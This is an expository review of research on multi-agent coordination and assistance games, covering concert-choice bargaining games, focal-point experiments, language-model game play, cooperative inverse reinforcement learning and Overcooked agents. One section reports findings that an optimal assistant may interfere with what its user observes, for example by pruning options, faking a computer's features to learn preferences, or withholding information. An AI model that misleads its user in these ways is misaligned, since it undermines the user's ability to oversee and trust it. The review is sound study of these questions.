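| Either | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents get average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. If the other stays flexible, the first can raise its payoff to 4 by refusing to consider equality, and the second can raise its own to 2 by refusing to consider anything but equality. If both refuse, both get nothing. Choosing what to announce is therefore another game of Chicken. For either agent, flexibility has a higher expected payoff than insisting only if the partner insists more than a third of the time.

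The announcements need not be honest, either. The first player would much rather hear Stravinsky in company than Bach alone, but if its partner is flexible, it gains by pretending otherwise. It gains even more reliably if it can't back down. Stastny and colleagues quote Thomas Schelling's example of a board that authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house, then becomes unable to meet for several months. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house at that price, unless the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000. An AI agent that a developer trains and then releases may be similarly committed, even if no one intended this as a bargaining tactic.

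Choosing at random among the outcomes both players would accept doesn't remove the conflict, because the players can still argue about the odds. The player who prefers Bach would want the odds to favor Bach.

### What happened when learning agents played

Stastny and colleagues then trained agents separately and paired them in a repeated version of the game. One training method was LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff against the partner's present policy. A LOLA learner also considers how its adjustment will affect what the partner learns next. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs, the first player's update is

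θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ give the direction of steepest increase with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η set the size of the steps. The first added term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much the partner's policy matters to player 1 with how far player 1 can influence the direction in which the partner learns.

LOLA had already produced cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and its agents cooperated there even with agents from other training runs. In Bach or Stravinsky, when both agents came from the same run, the first player averaged 2.69 per round and the second 1.34. Most pairs had settled on one of the two concerts or on alternating between them. In cross-play, with partners from different runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70, about what each player could guarantee itself whatever its partner did. The first player can guarantee an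 average of 1.33 by choosing Bach at random a third of the time, and the second can guarantee 0.67 by choosing it at random two thirds of the time.

The experiment doesn't establish that the conflict of interest caused this drop. The LOLA agents lost about half their payoff in cross-play, but so do the agents in the matching game, who have no conflict of interest. The prisoner's dilemma is a poor control because it has only one outcome that everyone would call cooperative. A comparison with a repeated common-payoff game would have shown how much of the loss came from having several good outcomes and how much came from disagreeing about them.

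The second method deliberately introduces the disagreement. It is a version of tit-for-tat in which an agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy for partners who defect. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the total payoff and others to avoid inequality, with 40 runs of each kind, and had them play for 100 rounds. Two total-maximising agents from different runs averaged payoffs of 3.87 and 0.97, almost as much as agents trained together. Two inequality-averse agents averaged 2 each. When an agent of one kind played an agent of the other, both earned 0, whichever player followed which rule.

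The agents received a payoff of zero because each was committed to a different concert. Neither reacted to the other's behaviour because, as Stastny and colleagues note in their later paper, the method did not classify it as defection. This result illustrates the problem, but a payoff table can't show how often real developers would build incompatible ideas of fairness into their agents.

The later paper repeats the test in a small grid world where two agents collect coins. The agents must step on some coins together to collect them, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. The less favoured agent can sometimes collect a coin alone, which makes the payoffs more equal but lowers the total. Agents with the same welfare function again did slightly worse with partners from other runs, and agents with different welfare functions did much worse. This time some agents mistook a partner's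 attempt at fairness for defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues propose a remedy they call a norm-adaptive policy. The agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the repeated concert game, coordination then failed only between agents whose lists had nothing in common. But an agent with both welfare functions on its list ended up following whichever one a stubborn partner insisted on, so the flexibility that makes agents more robust also makes them more exploitable.

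### How a few cents can spoil a focal point

Unlike these agents, people have a shared culture to draw on, and Schelling thought it would help them even when their interests differed somewhat, since any agreement is better than none. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008) and found that labels that stand out often lead people to the same choice when payoffs are equal, but lose much of their effect when payoffs differ even very slightly.

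Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's first test, described in their web appendix, was hypothetical. They asked participants to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student and choosing, without communicating, between the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building across the street. Each would get $100 if they chose the same building. Ninety per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two participants picked at random would match 82 per cent of the time. In another version, one player would get $101 instead of $100 if they matched on the AT&T Building, and the other would get $101 if they matched on the Sears Tower. Only about 60 per cent then chose the Sears Tower, and the matching rate fell to 52 per cent, scarcely better than tossing coins. When the difference was $10 instead of $1, the rate was 50 per cent.

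A second test used real money and the plain labels X and Y, of which X is the more prominent. In the unequal versions, player 2 earned more if both chose X, and player 1 earned more if both chose Y:

| Lower and higher payoff for a match | Player 1 choosing X | Player 2 choosing X | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
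| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

With ten cents at stake, most players chose the option that was better for the other player, and they matched less often than they would have by choosing at random. With a dollar or more at stake, most chose the option that was better for themselves. Neither pattern suggests that players chose X because it was the obvious answer.

Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal through level-k thinking, in which people respond to a simple guess about how others behave. Suppose a player expects the partner to pick the partner's own favourite with probability *p*, slightly more than half. Going along with the partner earns 5*p* on average. With ten cents at stake, holding out earns 5.10(1 − *p*), so going along is better if *p* is above 0.505. With a dollar at stake, holding out earns 6(1 − *p*), so going along is better only if *p* is above 0.545. Anyone whose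 estimate lies between these figures will go along over ten cents and hold out over a dollar. Two such people fail to coordinate in either case, because they both go along or both hold out.

The change in the skyscraper question could make an AI partner fail to coordinate more often. A program that learned from equal payoffs to choose the Sears Tower would match nine people in ten. If it then met people whose payoffs differed by a dollar, it would match about six in ten, even though the buildings were the same and just as famous.

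Later experiments broadly confirm the effect, but they also show that a stronger focal point can undo part of it. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, showed pairs of people a pie with one red slice and asked each to choose a slice, paying them only if they chose the same one. The other slices were white, and adding more of them made the red one stand out more. In the games with a conflict, one white slice reversed the advantage that the red slice gave to the first player. The 210 participants in the main experiment each saw only one size of pie. The expected matching rates were:

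| Payoffs on red; payoffs on the special white slice | 2 slices | 3 slices | 7 slices | 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10; 10, 10 | 58% | 71% | 84% | 85% |
| 10.1, 10; 10, 10.1 | 50% | 57% | 63% | 61% |
| 11, 10; 10, 11 | 50% | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| 15, 6; 6, 15 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| 20, 10; 10, 11 | 58% | 46% | 46% | 52% |

With 11 slices, a payoff conflict of a tenth of a point lowers matching from 85 to 61 per cent. Raising the difference to nine points lowers it by only another four percentage points. The presence of a conflict seems to matter much more than its size, so results from common-payoff games may not apply even approximately when interests are nearly aligned.

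The last row resembles the lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, because the red slice gives the larger total and the white slice is more equal. Making red more prominent didn't improve matching there. This doesn't necessarily mean people disagreed about fairness, since the second player also earned slightly more from the white slice.

A follow-up with 98 people gives more grounds for optimism. They saw pies of every size and chose red more often. With only two slices and a conflict of a tenth of a point, 85 per cent chose it, compared with 54 per cent in the main experiment. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that the larger pies made it obvious that the red slice was useful, and people then applied the same rule to the smaller ones. They also summarise several earlier attempts to reduce the damage from conflict by changing the payoffs. Emphasising the players' common interest helped somewhat,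 while changing how much players knew about each other's payoffs was mostly ineffective. In a bargaining game where players claimed discs, conflict did harm, but less than Crawford and colleagues had found.

A conflict of interest can make people overlook a good focal point, but focal points can also fail without one. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered pairs of students $5 each for choosing the same item from a short list. Given two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. Given Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38 per cent chose Shanghai, and the rest divided almost evenly between the presidents. When a different group had to find the item that differed from the others, 92 per cent picked Shanghai. People could see the solution, but many didn't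 use it when every option was famous. So the equal-payoff results in the other experiments depend partly on well-chosen labels.

### Language models, drivers and pedestrians

Language models are trained on text about both skyscrapers and presidents, so they might share some of these human habits. It matters more for this debate whether an ability to coordinate goes with a willingness to cooperate when interests conflict, and the widest comparison so far suggests that it doesn't. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games against one another and against fixed strategies. The models' scores in the coordination games ranged only from 62 to 85 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the first section, the rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5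 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Judged by their coordination scores alone, these models would have looked like similar partners. One or two games of the prisoner's dilemma would not have revealed all their differences either. Over ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. Generosity also didn't carry over to bargaining games, where models that cooperated more did not demand smaller shares.

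These differences also changed quickly. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from about 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to almost zero with GPT-5 Nano, while it rose among Google's models. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are dated, but the lesson that coordination scores are a poor guide to cooperation doesn't depend on them. The lesson applies less directly to Bach or Stravinsky, because cooperation is less clearly defined there than in the prisoner's dilemma, and an overall coordination score doesn't show whether models match less often when they prefer different outcomes.

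Agents that learn during play might at least avoid the worst failures. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that form beliefs about their partners from past rounds and respond increasingly well to those beliefs. If the game goes on forever and each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to its partner's actual strategy, the agents eventually play something close to an equilibrium. Such agents would not keep scoring zero in Bach or Stravinsky, as the two tit-for-tat agents did, because no equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players less than the 1.33 and 0.67 they can guarantee alone.

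But always choosing Bach and always choosing Stravinsky are both equilibria, and the theorem does not determine who gives way or how many rounds the players waste first. Kang's experiments can't show this either, because they paired one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, with copies of itself, while the failures that Stastny and colleagues describe appear when agents come from different sources.

Some evidence also comes from people playing with AI. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, built a game in which one player controls a car and the other a pedestrian, and both want to cross the same junction. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for every moment spent speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. A collision erases both scores and deducts 100 points from the car and 150 from the pedestrian.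 Both players want to avoid a crash, but each wants the other to wait.

Yang and colleagues first gave five language models the rules and asked what they would do at moments taken from recorded human games. Three of the models raised the estimated risk of collision but crossed first no more often than people did. A fourth crossed first more often but took more risks, and the fifth was safer but gave way too much. Telling the models to put safety first made them too timid. Asking them to infer the other player's intentions before acting didn't solve the problem.

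The researchers then compared the good and bad encounters in a set of 3,456 between human players. In the good ones, it became clear early who would go first. One player pressed on while the other yielded, and priority usually went to the player with the advantage in speed or position. Instructions based on these habits improved all five models. Yang and colleagues also used them to train a small, fast program that could play with people in real time. The total score in its games was nearly four times that of a baseline strategy and 43 per cent higher than that of human pairs.

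This is good evidence that conventions remain useful when interests conflict, at least when both sides recognise the same ones, but weaker evidence that an agent can protect its own interests, because the total can be higher even if one side does most of the waiting. Drivers who learned that a certain kind of AI always yields would also have a reason to stop yielding to it.

### What shared-payoff research can and cannot contribute

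Defenders of common-payoff games can answer that much of this already arises in those games. Bach or Stravinsky includes a matching problem, since even players who have agreed on Stravinsky must both turn up at the right concert. They need to predict each other and recognise conventions, just as they would if their payoffs were the same. Stastny and colleagues detected their agents' failures with cross-play, which they took from work on Other-Play. They also describe their norm-adaptive method as a more general form of one that the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed in 1999 for pure coordination games. An agent that can't work out which side of the road its partner is using is unlikely to do better when the two also disagree about who should go first.

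The reply makes a convincing case for building these skills, but it doesn't show that they are enough. Common-payoff games give agents no practice in bargaining, because there is nothing to divide. They also can't teach an agent when to make or believe a threat, since punishing a partner lowers the punisher's own payoff just as much and brings no better share later. And since nobody in such a game gains by pretending, an agent can safely take its partner's signals as honest. In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that does this gives its partner a reason to claim that it will accept only one concert. Spotting and adopting a partner's convention is the skill that transfers best, but when interests partly conflict, the better an agent is at it, the more a stubborn partner can gain.

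A direct test would train agents on shared payoffs, then pair them in games that were identical except for a small conflict of interest. None of these experiments does that. Stastny and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same games, while Affonso and Kang used general-purpose language models whose training wasn't limited to either kind of game. The human experiments come closest, because Crawford and colleagues, and later researchers, changed the payoffs but kept the labels the same. Their results suggest that the first conflict in such a test should be very small, since a difference of ten cents changed what most people in one of the two roles chose.

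## The case for treating AI assistance as a shared-payoff game

Bargaining requires two parties with their own aims, but an AI assistant may not need aims of its own. A developer could try to build an assistant whose only aim is for its user to get what the user wants. The two would then share a payoff, and the remaining difficulty would be that the assistant doesn't know what the payoff depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposes this game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning an AI system with a person's values.

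Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. A robot could use it to learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot should then try to get coffee for the owner, not for itself. They also object that the usual methods assume the person acts efficiently and alone, which leaves no room for explaining, demonstrating or answering questions.

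### The formal game

Researchers now usually call the model an assistance game. It is a special case of the Dec-POMDP from the first section, with two players, a person and an assistant, who both see the state of the world. It adds a secret about the reward:

- a set Θ of possible values for a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants;
- a shared reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), which depends on θ as well as on the state s, the person's action aᴴ and the assistant's action aᴬ;
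- a prior P₀(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know.

At the start, θ is drawn at random from the prior, and only the person sees its value. Both players then act at each step and see each other's actions. The best pair of policies is still the one with the highest expected return, now averaged over the possible values of θ as well.

The assistant begins with the prior as its belief *b* about θ. If the person follows policy πᴴ, the assistant updates its belief after each of the person's actions by Bayes' rule:

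b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

A value of θ becomes more probable if a person with that θ would have been likely to act this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistant needs to track only this belief and the current state. In the general Dec-POMDP, each player has to reason about everything the partner may have seen. Here θ is the only private information, so the best pair of policies is exponentially easier to find, though often still very hard.

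### When an assistant should ask

Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee. The right drink pays both players 1 and the wrong one pays both −1. The assistant can also ask first, which costs both of them 0.2. If it thinks the likelier drink has probability *p*, bringing that drink pays on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

Asking always leads to the right drink, so it yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while acting at even odds yields 0. Asking remains better as long as 2*p* − 1 is less than 0.8, or *p* is below 0.9. The assistant asks because it shares the payoff and isn't sure what the payoff is, so nobody has to program it to be curious or considerate. The person answers honestly because a lie would lower the payoff for both of them.

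The answer changes if the person can send back a wrong drink. Suppose replacing it reduces the payoff by 0.3 because of delay and waste. At even odds, acting now yields 1 half the time and 0.7 the other half, an average of 0.85, so the assistant should bring a drink and replace it if it is wrong.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into assistants based on language models. Their method lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how much better the assistant would do after hearing it. The assistant asks only if that improvement outweighs the penalty for asking. In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences when it had other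 users as examples. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the method asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards.

Increasing ordinary reasoning was no substitute. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", apparently because it used the extra effort to write a better answer to the question as it interpreted it. But language models played all the users in these experiments, and real users may be less patient or less clear about what they want.

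### Why a person might teach

The person's best policy may be to do a task slightly worse than they could, so that the assistant learns more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is from 0 to 1. First the person makes two items, in any combination. Then the assistant makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

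Let θ be 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this choice at face value concludes that the person prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their own work is worth 1, but the robot infers that they value both and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the person's own work by 0.02 but raises the combined total by about 4.1.

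More generally, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way, even if the software assumes they don't.

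Teaching makes a convention necessary again, because an action can convey a message only if the assistant interprets it as one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

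A literal-minded robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape will then always place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape will do so half the time. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is *b*, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

2*b* / (1 + *b*)

This is below one half whenever *b* is below one third. Such a robot builds the tall shape whatever the person does. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot puts one on top, and if the person puts a block on top, the robot puts one at the side.

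A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is choosing with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the tall shape could have removed all doubt by placing a block on top, without lowering the payoff, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when signaling doesn't lower the payoff and each goal has its own signal, this reasoning gives the best possible result from any prior that doesn't rule out the true goal. They compare the resulting code to a focal point, because both players can derive it from how a person would build alone.

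Critics of pragmatic robots worry about people who aren't trying to teach. The block game shows why. If four people in five want the tall shape, the robots build the right one this often:

| | Person teaches | Person builds as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot does worse in the second column because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. A user who notices what a block at the side does can get either shape from then on, whereas nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot. This argument is persuasive for a robot that someone uses every day, but less so for one they are using for the first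 time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) left open whether a person and an assistant could learn a convention by working together. They acknowledged that their method for finding the best pair of policies assumes someone can program both players. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In its version, the game repeats, the person's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees only the person's action and the reward. Over time, the pair is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless two classes of computational problem that most experts think are different turn out to be the same.

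The players reach the guarantee sooner if they agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant. Halving the average shortfall then takes about four times as many rounds, instead of about 16 times as many. With or without the code, both the person and the assistant must follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which few users would do.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

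Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only when the person had a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It takes place in a small version of the building game Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house to be built. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either makes a mistake.

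A standard learning method failed because it had to learn to infer the goal and to act on that inference at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell, and another predicts what the person will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of moves, as AlphaZero does in chess and go, but relies on these predictions because the goal and the person's next moves are unknown.

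Training the assistant required a simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of one. The two that only maximised reward finished at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people, and produced the worst assistants. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of five recorded players with some planning and built at about the human rate. With this simulated partner, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 per cent and saved about four actions.

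Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

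The trial is small, and the imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human helper, so the result is weak evidence about imitation with plentiful data. But the trial does show that an assistant can learn to help real people in a game with a vast number of goals after practising only with simulated people. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. Training on users' approval can reward an assistant that merely fools the user, but such an assistant would score badly under this scheme.

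### Shared by assumption

In the Minecraft game, the payoffs were shared because the researchers wrote one scoring rule for both players and gave the person a blueprint. In the tea-or-coffee game, they are shared because each outcome is assigned the same number for both players. Neither game is evidence that an assistant on the market shares its user's payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast AI with employees, who have desires of their own. They write that misalignment in AI comes entirely from not knowing the right reward function, because if we knew it, "we could program it into an artificial agent." They assume that the agent will pursue whatever reward its developers specify, and that the developers will specify the user's.

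Developers may want something different from what users want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to talk like a normal person, while its users mainly wanted to be entertained. Even under the proposed chatbot training, the assistant's payoff would be the judge's score, which matches the user's payoff only as well as the judge understands the task.

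The best defence of the assistance game is that it describes what developers should build. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer it as a definition of the problem, and a definition can be useful even if no existing system meets it. But it can't support a prediction that assistants will ask, defer or teach unless someone has first shown that they share the human's payoff.

An assistant that shares the person's payoff can still start from a wrong prior. Suppose the right drink earns 1, the wrong drink loses 1, and asking first earns 0.8. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the person wants coffee, it won't ask, because it expects to earn 0.9 by acting. But if only 60 per cent of such people want coffee, it will average 0.2. A prior that gives hot chocolate a probability of zero is worse, because Bayes' rule can never raise it.

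Proponents can point to corrections as a remedy. The Minecraft assistant revised its guesses when players undid its work, and the pragmatic robot can overcome any prior that gives the right answer some probability. But the designers had helped both systems. The houses in the Minecraft trial were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as its training houses, and the robot had two candidate shapes, one of which was correct.

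### More than one user

An assistant with several users can't share everyone's payoff, even if it is perfectly built. Fickinger and colleagues consider an assistant that watches each person work, infers their preferences and then maximises the group's total payoff. This game is "no longer fully cooperative", they write, because each person wants the assistant to favour their own tastes. Someone who mildly prefers coffee can gain by acting as if they can't stand tea. Fickinger and colleagues also show that a computer can quickly find the most advantageous way to mislead one common type of learning program.

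A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that no inference method can entirely remove this temptation to pretend, unless it limits the choice to two outcomes, lets one person choose, or picks at random among rules of these kinds. The proposed remedy is to make people live with the results of their own demonstrations. If those results matter enough compared with what the assistant does later, honesty is best for everyone. In a vote among three people over three options, a voter can gain by lying for a third of possible preferences when only the group's decision counts, but for only a ninth when each person's own choice counts as much as the group's decision.

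This remedy works least well when assistance is most valuable. In the office-supplies example, the person makes two items and the robot makes at least 90. If the robot served several users, each would therefore lose very little by misrepresenting what they like. An assistant with several users also has to weigh one user's payoff against another's, which raises the same disputes over fairness as Bach or Stravinsky.

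### What an optimal assistant may hide

The original game also assumes that both players see the whole state. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, drop this assumption by giving each player private observations, as in a Dec-POMDP. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's payoff would ever interfere with what the person sees. An assistant interferes when it picks an action that leaves the person less informed than another action with otherwise identical effects.

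When an assistant and a person share a payoff, the best assistant sometimes reveals its own failures. Suppose an assistant installs software that works half the time, and the person must then decide whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a report on whether the software works, running the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and earns 0. If the assistant turns on error messages, the person runs the experiment only when it will succeed, and the average payoff rises to 0.5.

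But Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for the assistant to interfere. One is that it may know something it can't tell the person. If a person is choosing from a list of ten software versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of the system, the assistant does best to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

The assistant may also benefit from learning what the person likes. For example, someone might be choosing between two computers, neither of which has graphics processors. They care a great deal about graphics processors and only a little about the brand of chip, but their choice will reveal only their preference about the brand. If the assistant makes one computer appear to have graphics processors, it can learn the preference it needs for later jobs.

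Finally, because people make mistakes, an assistant should sometimes withhold information. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the value of each setting, while a summary only identifies the better one. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of error, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to its expected payoff. With the summary, the better setting has an expected payoff of 4, and the person chooses it 98 per cent of the time, averaging 3.93. With the manual, they choose it almost always when it is worth 7 but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1, averaging 3.86, so the assistant should provide only the summary.

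Emmons and colleagues offer several replies to this worry. The assistant doesn't need to edit the software list if it can tell the person which versions work, and the trick with the computers is unnecessary if the person can state their preferences. They also argue that a person who knows the assistant removes only incompatible versions gets more useful information from the shortened list than from the full one. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies that avoids interference, if interference is judged by what someone who knows the assistant's policy can learn. That pair may, however, depend on an odd convention, such as picking the first computer to mean "I like graphics processors".

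Free communication doesn't remove the third reason, which arises even when both players know the same things. Emmons and colleagues also accept that messages take time and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other. They stress that all the interference in their model is for the person's benefit. That follows from the assumption of a shared payoff, which a user can't check by looking at a shortened list. The missing versions may be incompatible, or the developer may prefer not to support them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose their interference and let users override it.

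## Whether agents trained in Overcooked work well with people

Overcooked's scoring rule guarantees that both players share a payoff, which a user can't easily check with an assistant. Researchers can therefore focus on whether an agent that has never played with a person can cook with one, and they have tested this with live players since 2019. The training methods differ mainly in who the agent practises with. Researchers judge the methods mostly by the shared score, though a good score doesn't prove that the two players worked together.

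### Practising with an imitation of a person

Carroll and colleagues started with recordings of pairs of people playing, about 16 for each kitchen. They used half of these to train an imitation of a human player, a program that predicts what a person would do next (behaviour cloning), and had the agent practise with it. They used the other half to produce the human proxy for testing. Agents that practised with the imitation from the start often let it do the cooking and never learned to play well themselves. In four of the five kitchens, the researchers therefore had the agent practise with itself first and brought in the imitation gradually.

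Sixty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took part in the live trial. Each person played a 400-step game, lasting about a minute, in each of the five kitchens. They played every game with the same kind of agent, which was either the one that had practised with the imitation, one trained by self-play, or one trained in a group of three. In three kitchens, people scored more with the agent that had practised with the imitation than with either of the other two agents. In the remaining kitchens, they scored about as much with it as with the better of the other two.

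The agent's overall lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when Carroll and colleagues left out games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking, for instance by getting in its way. With those games included, the lead over self-play just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), although the lead over the group-trained agent holds. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring coordination between willing partners, but less sense for predicting how an agent will fare with the public, since some people will certainly get in its way.

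In *Asymmetric Advantages*, the self-play agents used only the top pot and would wait there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In *Coordination Ring*, they usually played as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and kept colliding with anyone who went the other way until that person gave up. People learned to work around these habits, but the human proxy could not. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the imitation-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than in simulation.

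They also acknowledged that the imitation might have helped for a reason other than its resemblance to a person. It played more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may simply have exposed its partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether self-play would then be enough. Later researchers tried varying both the partners and the kitchens.

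### A pool of partners and no human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each settled on its own conventions. They saved three versions of every agent: one from before training, one that earned about half its final score, and the finished one. A new agent π then practised with all 96. In the notation of the first section, it learns to maximise

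E[ J(π, μ) ], with μ drawn at random from the pool.

The partners in the pool no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The agent did much better when its training pool included partly trained versions of the players. Paired with a human proxy, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained players. Fully trained players may take different routes around the kitchen, but none of them pauses or fails to fetch the plates. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people stand still for much of the game, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely encounters in a partner.

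Their live trial was larger than Carroll and colleagues' and gave each person more partners. They recruited 114 people through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the same five kitchens, with tomatoes in place of onions. Players earned ten cents for every dish, and the average bonus was $6.74, which works out to a little over three dishes a game.

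People delivered more dishes with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a group of 32 agents, or alongside a model that imitated human play (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred it to each of the others, although the evidence was weak for the comparison with the imitation-trained agent (p = 0.047). The imitation-trained agent may have been at a disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues trained their imitation models on about a third less human play per kitchen than Carroll and colleagues had used.

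### Partners that a model makes up

Even a large pool contains only the partners that someone has trained. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to fill the gaps with a method called GAMMA. They trained a neural network in two halves. The first half compresses a record of one player's moves into 16 numbers, written *z*, which stand for that player's style. The second half takes *z* and the game so far, and predicts the player's next move. Given a random *z*, the second half will play like a cook who never existed, often a blend of ones who did. The agent meets a new invented partner μ_z in every practice game and learns to maximise

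E[ J(π, μ_z) ], with *z* drawn from a normal distribution.

The records can come from programs, people or both. In the version that uses both, the researchers first train the network on many games between programs, then adjust it on a few human games. They also draw *z* from around the average of the human players, so that the agent practices with partners who play roughly as people do.

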